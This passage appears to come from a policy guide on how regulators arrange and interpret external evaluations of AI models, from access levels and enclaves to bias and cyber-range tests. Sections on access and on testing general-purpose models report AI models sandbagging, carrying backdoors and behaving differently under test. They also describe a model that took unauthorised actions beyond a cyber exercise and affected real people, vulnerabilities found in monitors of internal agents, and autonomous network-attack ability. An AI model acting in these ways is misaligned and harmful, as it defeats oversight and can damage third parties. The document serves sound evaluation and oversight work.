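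The Commission's rules address some of these gaps. The 12-month review should identify recent consulting work and most of an expert's recent jobs, and the panel's declaration covers the previous five years. Neither clearly covers a job offer made during the evaluation, although the expert's duty to stay independent throughout probably requires them to report it.

Evaluators should have less reason to fear losing access when an authority can order the provider to grant it. The provider can't shut out an evaluator the Commission has appointed. But an evaluator that relies on the provider's goodwill for access in its other research could still lose that access. An authority could ask evaluators to list any access they have or are seeking, and could offer them regular public work so that they rely less on the companies.

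An authority can also divide the work so that people with ties to the provider contribute their knowledge without controlling the result. A former employee, for example, could explain how the provider's testing tools work, while people without such ties choose the tests, run them and write the conclusions. In the longer run, governments can train their own testers, as the UK has done at its AI Security Institute. They will have to compete with AI companies for staff, and some testers will eventually leave for the companies whose models they tested.

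## Setting up technical access for an evaluation

An evaluator can test only what the provider gives it access to. Under Article 2 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, when the Commission orders access to a general-purpose model by formal decision, it must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, including the deadline. It may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how much text it can produce in a given time).

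The access may include:

- an API;
- "internal access", which the regulation doesn't define but which presumably means the provider's own internal tools;
- the source code;
- the weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction.

The Commission can ask for everything that the provider's employees can use, and the wording allows it to go further. The main limit is that the access must suit the evaluation's objectives. For example, the AI Office would struggle to justify demanding a model's weights just to count how often the model repeats song lyrics.

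The provider must also make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. Ordinary features of a commercial service could impede it, such as a daily cap on questions, a filter that blocks any mention of weapons, or software that suspends suspicious accounts. A provider could dispute what "materially" means, so the Commission should name in its decision the constraints it wants removed.

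### Keeping the test questions from the provider

When a tester uses an API, the provider receives the questions on its servers as readable text and may log them. Article 2(3) lets the Commission require the provider to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

Logged test questions can end up in training data. A later model could then answer them from memory, so a high score would be weak evidence of its ability. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Xu and colleagues found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of about half of the 31 models they examined. Questions can leak by accident, even if the provider has promised not to use them.

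The provider could also learn from the log which danger the AI Office is looking for. Its engineers could then train the model to handle the logged questions without fixing the underlying fault, and its lawyers could start preparing a defence before the AI Office has any findings.

Providers can fairly object to turning off logging during an evaluation, because logs help them spot a stolen account or a tester who misuses the model. A sensible compromise is for the provider to record login times and the amount of text, but not its content. The Commission then needs to keep its own complete record, because nobody else could reconstruct a disputed test. If the AI Office is testing whether the provider's monitoring catches misuse, full logging has to stay on for that part.

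### What each level of access adds

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors who can only send questions and read answers will miss serious faults. Auditors can try only a small fraction of possible inputs, so a model could pass every test and still contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase sets off.

Suppose the AI Office wants to know whether a model can break into a company's network without human help. Its evaluators build a practice network and start with an ordinary account on the public API. If the model refuses to attack, they learn that its safeguards worked this time, but not whether it could have broken in.

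They then ask for **an API with the safeguards removed**. The provider switches off the separate filters that screen questions and answers, and supplies a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it has not trained to refuse. This version attacks the network but stops halfway. The evaluators can also compare the two versions to work out how much protection the safeguards add.

**Visible reasoning** may explain why the model gave up. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but a provider may show users only a summary, or nothing. In the full text, evaluators might find that the model misread an error message, which a better tool could fix, or that it failed on purpose. METR, a non-profit AI evaluator, lacked this evidence when it tested OpenAI's o3. The Future of Life Institute (2026) quotes METR's warning that the test was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning deliberate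 underperformance. Reasoning text is useful evidence but not proof, because it may omit some of what drives the model's behaviour.

With **fine-tuning**, the evaluators train the model further on examples they have chosen, such as successful attacks on similar networks. If a little training raises its success rate sharply, the model probably had most of the skill already, though the training may have taught it something new. Providers could also return log-probabilities, which indicate the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. These make some estimates more precise without asking more questions.

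**Weights and activations** let evaluators look inside the model for causes of its behaviour. Activations are the numbers the model calculates while processing an input. For example, evaluators can search them for patterns that tend to accompany lying, then change those patterns and see whether the behaviour changes. They can also calculate which small changes to an input would most affect the output, which is a much faster way to search for a backdoor than guessing trigger phrases.

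**Training data and internal documents** show how the model came to behave as it does. The evaluators can check whether a solution to their practice network was in the training data, or whether the provider's own tests gave a different result. Apollo Research recommends that outsiders also examine the later stages of training, including intermediate versions of the model and the reward signals. If training rewarded the model for completing tasks even when it broke rules, evaluators could find that in the records but might never provoke the behaviour when testing the finished model.

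| Level | Extra cost | What can leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public API | Usage fees | The test questions |
| Safeguards removed | A separate version that the provider must maintain and guard | Dangerous help, if a tester misuses the model or loses control of an account |
| Visible reasoning | Time to read it | Text that a rival could use to train its own model |
| Fine-tuning | Computing power and extra time | The testers' examples and their ways around the safeguards |
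| Weights and activations | Specialist staff and strong security | Details of the model's design or, at worst, the model itself |
| Training data and documents | Staff time on both sides | How the provider selects its data, and known weaknesses |

Later research mostly supports Casper and colleagues where the aim is to find hidden behaviour. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* cites 2025 work by Che and colleagues and by Hofstätter and colleagues suggesting that altering a model's internals can uncover dangerous abilities that ordinary questions miss. The main exception is the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, in which extra queries were more useful than deeper access for measuring an average gap between groups. These results are compatible, because a large sample of answers can be used to estimate an average but may contain no sign of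 a backdoor.

Deeper access is also of little use to evaluators who don't have time to use it. The Code of Practice treats 20 working days as the minimum for most model evaluations, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reports that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 got about a week. Testers with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests and can't rerun those that fail. An authority with only a week would probably gain more from a version of the model without safeguards than from its weights.

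### Where the testing happens

Testing is simplest on the provider's servers, because the model stays there and the provider already has the hardware and software to run it. The provider can even offer deep access by building an API that lets evaluators read activations or fine-tune the model without getting a copy of the weights. But evaluators have to trust that logging is off and that the model they are testing is the one named in the decision.

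If the authority runs the model on its own servers, it can keep its questions secret and knows which file it is testing. This works well for open-weight models. For closed models, the authority would need expensive hardware, the provider's own software and enough security to protect the weights, which are among the company's most valuable assets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that governments increasingly see stolen weights as a threat to national security. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights to keep its test questions secret.

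A secure room suits source code and documents, which people need to read but not take away. The provider or the authority can host it. Visitors leave their phones outside, use accounts that expire automatically and work on computers that record which files they open. The host controls the room, so evaluators who bring secret test questions into a provider's building may still expose them to the provider. The authority could instead hold the documents at its own offices, much as the Commission did when X's advisers came to read its file, and run the tests elsewhere.

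Protected hardware tries to keep both the model and the questions secret. It relies on a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the company running the machine can't read it. As Trask and colleagues describe it, an evaluation works like this:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip. The chip uses a key derived from them to sign messages, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.
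2. The enclave starts with a fresh encryption key, which disappears when it shuts down.
3. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software in the enclave. The provider and the evaluator each check that it matches the software they agreed to use.
4. The provider sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, over encrypted connections.
5. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, releases the results to whoever should have them and shuts down.

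Each side may want to hide some of its code, but hidden code could leak the other side's secrets. The proposed solution lets either side redact sections of its code if the enclave can verify that those sections use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider prove mathematically that it ran a particular calculation without revealing the model's weights. For now, it needs too much computation to be practical for large models.

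### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced a test of this kind on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google DeepMind's smaller commercial models. Two organisations tested the model in an enclave on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons on topics including cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

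Earlier trials had used less valuable material. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) tried the method on GPT-2, an old public model, with five rows of a public data set. OpenMined, which makes the software that coordinated the new pilot, calls it the first in which both sides had real secrets to protect, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

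The pilot is evidence that the method can run, but Trask and colleagues give no scores for Gemini, so it doesn't establish that the method finds faults other methods miss. They put the computing overhead below 5%, a figure they take from Nvidia. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. A standard contract and tested software could cut much of this work for regulators.

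The secrecy was also weaker than "double-blind" suggests. Gemini relies on Google's proprietary code, and removing it was too large a job for the pilot. AVERI therefore knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect everything that ran alongside its questions. Outsiders also couldn't fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm what was in it.

Google's other roles are a bigger problem for a regulator. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't collude. In the pilot, Google made the model, ran the cloud and verified the signed fingerprint. An evaluator that distrusts the provider would want a different company to run the machine and would do its own check of the signature. The AI Office could require this in an access decision, though the provider might object to sending its weights, even encrypted, to a competitor's data centre.

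The largest models need many chips working together, which Trask and colleagues describe as the next step. The method also suits fixed lists of questions better than open-ended investigation, because both sides have to approve new code before it runs. An enclave provides proof only of what ran inside it, so the AI Office would also have to compare the weights in the enclave with those on the provider's public service to confirm that customers get the same model.

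### Embedded evaluation

None of these arrangements helps much if the danger comes from how a company uses a model internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluations itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the problem supports it.

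The AI Office defines an embedded evaluation as one in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The definition appears in the European Commission's call for participants of 27 November 2026. The Office plans an online workshop in January 2027 on what qualifications embedded evaluators need, how much access they should have and for how long, and what they may publish. It has also asked how to settle disputes when evaluators want to widen their investigation.

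*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the research organisation GovAI, describes two early trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In the second trial, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI. The researchers had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to hand a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

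The trial at Anthropic is good evidence for embedding, since an API test of a finished model would not have reached those monitoring systems. However, the trial involved only one person examining part of one system, which is much less than continuous supervision. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay permanently and cover monitoring, agents' permissions, and whether the models behave as intended. If the company refuses a request for information, it should have to give a specific reason.

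Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) starts from the developer's safety claims, which evaluators try to confirm or disprove. If a company claims that it monitors every internal agent, evaluators could draw up their own list of agents and look for one without a monitor. This approach gives evaluators a clear task and leads to a finding that outsiders can understand. It works less well for dangers the company has made no claims about, so evaluators also need time to follow up things they notice by chance.

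The AI Evaluator Forum is more concerned with the evaluators' position. Its minimum conditions include the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, private conversations with staff, direct contact with the company's board, and protection from retaliation, including continued funding after an unflattering report. More than 100 people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, had signed the letter.

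Companies have promised more access than they have so far delivered. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-like access in September 2026. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but considers them well short of that pledge. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI under "scoped rules of access", looking at whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety training. Apollo is allowed to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which is important because readers can't judge a reassuring report without knowing what its writers were unable to see.

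#### Capture and publication

Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may start to see things as the company does. Bank supervisors have the same problem. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised large banks, where its examiners worked on site. He found that supervisors often deferred to the banks, and one employee told his team that capture had set in within three weeks.

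An evaluator's personal interest can have the same effect. The job offers and hopes of future access that Bak-Coleman warns about probably matter more when the evaluator works in the company's offices. A company that can end the arrangement at any time has influence over every evaluator, even if it never makes a job offer.

Rotating evaluators, temporarily barring them from working for the company afterwards, and embedding more than one organisation would all reduce the risk. The AI Office lists the first two as possible topics for the workshop. The drawback of rotation is that evaluators need time to learn a company's systems. An authority could keep a small team on site for several months and have a second team, which has never worked there, review the first team's evidence and conclusions.

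Publication is the other weak point, because evaluators with more access see more secrets that they can't publish. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow only temporary redactions, to protect interests such as trade secrets, customers, privacy and security. Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports at least every three months, in which evaluators keep editorial control and indicate whether a redaction affects the conclusions. A report that omits a technical detail is still useful to the public if the evaluators disclose that the detail matters. If a company can delete a finding without trace, the report could falsely reassure readers, which may be worse than having no report.

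It is unclear whether the Commission could order every part of an embedded evaluation. Article 2 allows access at the level of the provider's employees, but Article 92 of the Act concerns access to a model. The provider could argue that access to a model does not include interviews with staff, desks in its offices or systems that monitor other software. The AI Office could obtain many of the documents through a request for information, but interviews and desks would probably need the provider's consent.

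Remote access is usually enough to find out what a model can do. Embedding staff in a company is worth the risk of capture when the aim is to learn how it controls unreleased models, because outsiders have almost no other way to find out.

### A specimen access decision

The invented example below again concerns whether a model can break into a company's network. A real decision would also state its legal basis, its reasons and the fines for refusal.

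| Term | Specimen content | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | M-4 as released on 3 May 2027, identified by the fingerprint of its weights, plus the helpful-only version | The provider can't update or swap the model during the test |
| Access | API with full reasoning and log-probabilities, fine-tuning, and remote tools for reading and changing activations | The weights can stay on the provider's servers |
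| Safeguards | Every task runs twice: with the public safeguards, and on the helpful-only version with filters off | Separates what the model can do from what users can get it to do |
| Throughput | At least 1,000 generated tokens per second in total and 50 in each session, day and night | Ordinary rate limits would leave too few runs |
| Token budget | 850 million generated tokens for the main test, and 150 million for follow-up | The provider can plan its capacity |
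| Logging | Login times and token counts only | The questions stay secret |
| Duration | 20 working days from the day access works, plus one for each day of failure | Delay doesn't shorten the test |
| Accounts | Six named evaluators, whose accounts expire on the last day | Limits the damage from a stolen password |
| Contact person | A named engineer and a deputy, who reply within four working hours and don't see the questions | Technical faults don't use up the time |

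A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. The regulation doesn't specify who pays for generating a billion tokens, so the decision should also specify that.

The provider may request a later deadline, giving reasons, before the original one expires. The Commission must then consider whether the delay would harm the investigation. The 20 days start only once access works, so an extension would postpone the test without shortening it.

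The throughput figure is easy to overlook, but it largely determines how many attempts the evaluators can make. The estimate below makes these assumptions:

- The evaluators spend the first week setting up and the last week following up surprises, which leaves two weeks, or 1,209,600 seconds, for the main test.
- Crashes and waiting for tools waste 30% of the capacity.
- One run, meaning one attempt at one task, uses 500,000 generated tokens.
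- There are 40 tasks and two safeguard settings, so the evaluators divide the runs among 80 combinations.

The number of runs is then:

throughput × 1,209,600 × 0.7 / 500,000

The last column of the table is based on a hypothetical model that succeeds at a task in only 10% of attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Tokens per second | Runs in two weeks | Attempts per combination | Chance of seeing the ability at least once |
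| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | about 340 | 4 | 34% |
| 1,000 | about 1,700 | 21 | 89% |
| 2,000 | about 3,400 | 42 | 99% |

At 200 tokens per second, the evaluators would probably report, wrongly, that the model can't do the task, even though the provider had given them the right model, with the safeguards off, for the full 20 days. An increase to 1,000 tokens per second is worth a dispute with the provider, but a further increase to 2,000 adds much less.

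Run length is the least certain assumption. If the agent needs 5 million tokens per run instead of 500,000, the evaluators get a tenth as many runs and would have to drop most of the tasks or ask for more capacity. They should measure a few trial runs in the first week, and the decision should let them adjust the budget afterwards.

The decision also needs to set a minimum speed for each session, because an agent has to take its steps in order. A run of 10 million tokens takes about 2.3 days at 50 tokens per second. If the provider reached the same total by offering many sessions at 5 tokens per second each, that run would take 23 days, which is longer than the two weeks.

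## What evaluators can test and what their results show

Evaluators can measure how well a high-risk system serves its stated purpose, and for whom. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so evaluators look for dangerous abilities, check whether the safeguards hold, and observe how the model behaves as an agent, carrying out a task with tools and little supervision.

### Testing a high-risk system

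#### Accuracy on new cases

Logs show how a system performed on cases a deployer has already handled. If the system is new, or nobody recorded the outcomes, evaluators have to run their own cases through it. The vendor must not have used these cases to build or adjust the system, because the system could then reproduce memorized answers.

Most of the hiring-tool providers that the ICO audited in 2023 and 2024 kept their training and test data separate, but Simmons & Simmons' *AI in recruitment* describes one that may have used the same data for both. The ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report* also found cases where providers had not tested accuracy enough. As with the Dutch audit of nine algorithms, a review of companies' practices can't replace a test of the tool itself.

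For an emergency-call triage tool, the test could run like this:

1. The evaluators fix the version, the alert threshold and the definition of an urgent call before they see any results.
2. They collect recent recordings from the city that uses the tool.
3. Two doctors who can't see the tool's ratings decide independently which calls were urgent, and a third settles disagreements.
4. The evaluators run every call through the tool and count misses and false alarms for each group of callers.

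Hiring tools are harder to test because nobody finds out how rejected applicants would have done in the job. Evaluators can compare a tool's ranking with the judgement of experienced recruiters, but that measures agreement with people who may share the tool's biases.

A system can do much worse on new cases than its developer reported. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran a commercial hospital tool on records from 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. They measured how often the tool gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it. They found 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% the developer had reported and the 50% expected from random scores. At the alert threshold they used, the tool missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. The researchers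 defined sepsis differently from the developer, which may explain part of the gap.

#### Altered inputs

Article 15 of the AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be robust. Evaluators can test this by changing the input in ways that shouldn't affect the decision. They might change the file type, layout or wording of a CV given to a hiring tool, or add background noise to a recording given to a triage tool. They should list the changes in advance and count how often these alter the final decision, since a small shift in a score may have no effect on anyone.

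Evaluators should begin by submitting the same input several times. In July 2026, Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reported tests of two recruitment platforms in which the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores. Suppose a tool's scores for one CV vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the employer shortlists everyone who scores 70 or more. A candidate whose average score is 71 would miss the shortlist more than a third of the time by chance.

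#### Paired tests

In a paired test, evaluators submit two applications that differ only in one attribute, such as the sex that the name suggests. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write realistic CVs, most of them near the cut-off, since a tool will shortlist an outstanding candidate and reject a hopeless one whatever the name.
2. Make two copies of each CV and change only the name. Use many different names, because any one name can also suggest age or social class.
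3. Submit the copies in random order, far enough apart that the tool doesn't treat them as duplicates.
4. Include some pairs with the same name on both copies, to measure how often the outcome changes by chance.
5. Count the pairs in which the tool shortlisted only one of the two copies.

Suppose the evaluators submit 400 pairs of CVs and both copies get the same outcome in 340 of them. In the other 60, the tool shortlists only the man 42 times and only the woman 18 times. If the names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. The evaluators can report a gap of 24 in 400, or 6 percentage points, for CVs like these.

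Wilson and Caliskan (2024) ran a large test of this kind in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They put names associated with different groups on more than 500 CVs and had three language models match the CVs to job descriptions by comparing lists of numbers, much like the bank's system that Punzi and colleagues studied. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the comparisons and women's names in only 11%. The researchers tested the models directly, so a commercial tool that removes names before scoring might do better.

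A test that finds no discrimination doesn't rule it out. A hiring tool can ignore names and still score applicants lower for part-time work, which is more common among women. Evaluators can test each such feature with separate pairs of applications, but they have to think of it first. Checking the tool's decisions about real applicants can reveal gaps between groups that nobody thought to test for.

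#### Human overseers

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A provider can meet part of this duty with an override button, but the button helps only if staff notice when to press it.

To test this for the triage tool, evaluators could have dispatchers handle recorded calls at their normal pace. Some would work without the tool, and others would see its suggestions, including a few that the evaluators had deliberately made wrong. The evaluators would count how many planted errors the dispatchers corrected and how many good suggestions they overturned. The errors should be about as rare as in real use, because people who keep seeing mistakes become more suspicious. The test must therefore be large. If 5% of suggestions are wrong, 20 dispatchers must handle 100 calls each to produce 100 errors.

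A good tool may add little to what good staff already do. When researchers ran the Copenhagen software for recognising cardiac arrests on old recordings, it missed fewer arrests than dispatchers had. Blomberg and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, then tested it on live calls, showing dispatchers its alerts for a random selection of the calls it flagged. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of confirmed arrests in flagged calls with the alerts and 90.5% without them, a difference that could well be due to chance.

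People may also adopt a tool's mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened candidates for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. An authority that finds bias in a hiring tool should therefore ask for evidence before accepting that a recruiter's final check removes it.

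### Testing a general-purpose model

The three main kinds of test need different set-ups, and a reassuring result leaves a different doubt in each.

| Test | Question | Set-up | Doubt after a reassuring result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capability | Can the model do this at all? | Safeguards off, good tools, a large budget | The evaluators may not have got the model's best performance |
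| Safeguards | Can people get this help from the public version? | Public settings, with skilled people trying to get round them | Someone more skilled or patient may succeed |
| Agent behaviour | Does the model stay within its instructions? | A realistic task in which breaking the rules would help | The model may act differently when it doesn't suspect a test |

Strong safeguards make a model's dangerous abilities less of a concern only if the developer keeps the weights private, because users can remove the safeguards once the weights are published. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) criticises Meta's safety tests of its open-weight Llama 3 on this ground. Meta measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, but did not account for cheap further training that removes the refusals.

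Safeguard tests are most useful when they measure how much effort a bypass takes, since a determined expert can often find one eventually. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way round one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. An authority should ask who tried, for how long and with what access, because failure to find a bypass is weak evidence if only two people tried for an afternoon.

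Agent tests can harm people outside the test. In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access deliberately left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. That rate of 21% (95% interval about 11% to 35%) applies only to this exercise with the safeguards off. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions more often than earlier OpenAI models.

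#### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators try different instructions, give the model suitable tools, let it work for longer or train it further on similar tasks. If they do this badly, they understate the danger. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that a tool broke, the instructions were unclear or the budget ran out.

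A test with only a few attempts can mislead evaluators. AISI reports that on an earlier simulated network, Claude Mythos Preview got through an average of 22 of the exercise's 32 steps and completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts. At that success rate, an evaluator who made only three attempts would have had a 34% chance of never seeing it complete the exercise. AISI plots progress against the number of tokens spent, with some runs using up to 100 million.

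The token budget also affects forecasts. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cybersecurity task that leading models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes that this estimate was based on a limit of 2.5 million tokens. With a higher limit, the models might well have completed longer tasks.

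No test can prove that elicitation was good enough, but an authority can look for signs that it was. Performance should have levelled off as the budget grew, and the evaluators should have read the failed runs and ruled out trivial causes. Ideally, a second team should also have tried its own methods. Paskov and colleagues propose making strong elicitation, including further training of the model, part of a common standard.

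Very strong elicitation can overstate the risk from ordinary use, since ordinary users may never get the same performance. It is reasonable if the authority is worried about well-funded attackers. When the risk comes from ordinary use, evaluators should also report what the model does with ordinary instructions.

#### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026 AISI published a capability test of three OpenAI models on its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Designers had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but not in this one. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

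| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The widely reported figures of five hours and $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's single best run.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance in public use. The models had no internet access. The test network had automated security controls but nobody watching and responding. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

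A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after first getting into the network. The error makes the result weaker evidence about breaking in from outside, but it affects the findings about movement inside the network much less. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

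The test shows that both Astra models can find and carry out an attack on a well-designed network without human help if they start with some internal access. Their success is unlikely to be luck. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which would happen only about 5% of the time if its true success rate on this range were 78%. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before.

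The test doesn't establish that the models could get into a real company unnoticed or stay there once its security staff responded. It also gives little evidence of what a member of the public could do with the released version, which OpenAI launched with tighter safeguards. But Thesis9 quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling", because the range didn't test the limit of the models' abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence, since AISI says more time, more tokens or different instructions might have changed them.

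The NCSC responded that progress in advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations" (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*). That seems fair even though the testing had no defenders. A company can no longer count on its network being safe because an attack would take weeks of skilled work, since a model can do much of that work for $168.

### Judging a result

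#### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a model fails in a proportion p of runs, and each run is independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test of 3,000 runs produces no failures, the upper bound on the true failure rate is about 0.1%, though the rate could be zero. If people used the model a million times a day in the same way as in the test, a failure rate at that upper bound would mean about 1,000 failures a day.

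The bound holds only under the test's own conditions, and three common problems make it too low:

- The runs may not be independent. If 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times, and the model always reacts to a scenario in the same way, the evaluators really have 30 observations. The bound is then 9.5%.
- The checker may miss failures. If the software that grades the runs catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.2%.
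- Real users may do things that the scenarios didn't include. No formula can correct for this.

Running a long test many times is expensive. At $168 each, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000. AISI has published a tool, optstop, that continues testing where the result is still uncertain and stops where it is precise enough. Evaluators should choose their stopping rule in advance, because otherwise they could stop just before a likely failure.

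#### Validity and reproducibility

Internal validity means that a result is true of the test itself and not caused by a flaw in the method. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, first reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 98% to 2% in three months. All the numbers in that test were prime, so a model that had only changed its usual answer from yes to no would have appeared to lose the ability. When the researchers used a mix of prime and other numbers, they found a smaller but still large drop, from 84% to 51%.

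Difficulty labels can also mislead. The security firm Irregular sorts its hacking challenges by difficulty. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. Either the labels didn't match what was difficult for that model, or there were too few challenges to tell. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39% respectively, and neither model solved any challenges at the top level, Elite. It would be risky to conclude from the Elite result that a model can't do comparable work outside the test.

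External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the test setting. The lack of defenders in Zero Energy is a problem for external validity, and AISI acknowledged the same gap in its earlier ranges. Paskov and colleagues want evaluators to record how the test environment resembles the real one and how it differs. An authority can use this record to decide which difference matters most and pay for one more test of it.

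A result is reproducible if another team gets the same answer with the same inputs, code and conditions. Paskov and colleagues cite research in which ten identical runs of one science test gave noticeably different scores, so the score from a single run may be unreliable. Evaluators should save every input and output, the code, the settings and the exact version of the model. If the provider retires that version before a dispute reaches court, the saved outputs may be the only evidence anyone can check.

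#### From a score to a legal finding

The AI Act sets few numerical limits for performance. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting a maximum error rate. The 6-point gap in the hiring example is therefore not a breach by itself. The authority has to connect the gap to a duty, for instance by showing that the vendor's test data contained too few women or that the vendor never considered sex discrimination in its risk management. An equality body would ask different questions about the same result, such as whether the employer had treated an applicant unlawfully.

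The link between test scores and the law is even weaker for general-purpose models. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that a highly capable model isn't necessarily high-risk and a less capable one can still be dangerous. He proposes classifying models by both general ability and results on tests for specific harms. He also warns that fixed lists of questions can miss unforeseen harms and that skilled attackers can get around such tests.

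A strong result on Zero Energy could support the "serious and substantiated concern" that the Commission needs before it can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission would also want evidence about the model's safeguards and who can use it. A fine requires a breach of the Act, such as failing to run the required tests, which is a breach even if the model turns out to be harmless. A provider that has properly assessed and reduced the risks can comply fully while selling a model with dangerous abilities.

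AISI says its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in OpenAI's safety framework. The rating has no legal meaning under the Act, but a provider that gave a risk this rating would struggle to persuade the Commission that the risk was minor.

### Checking that the tested system is the one in use

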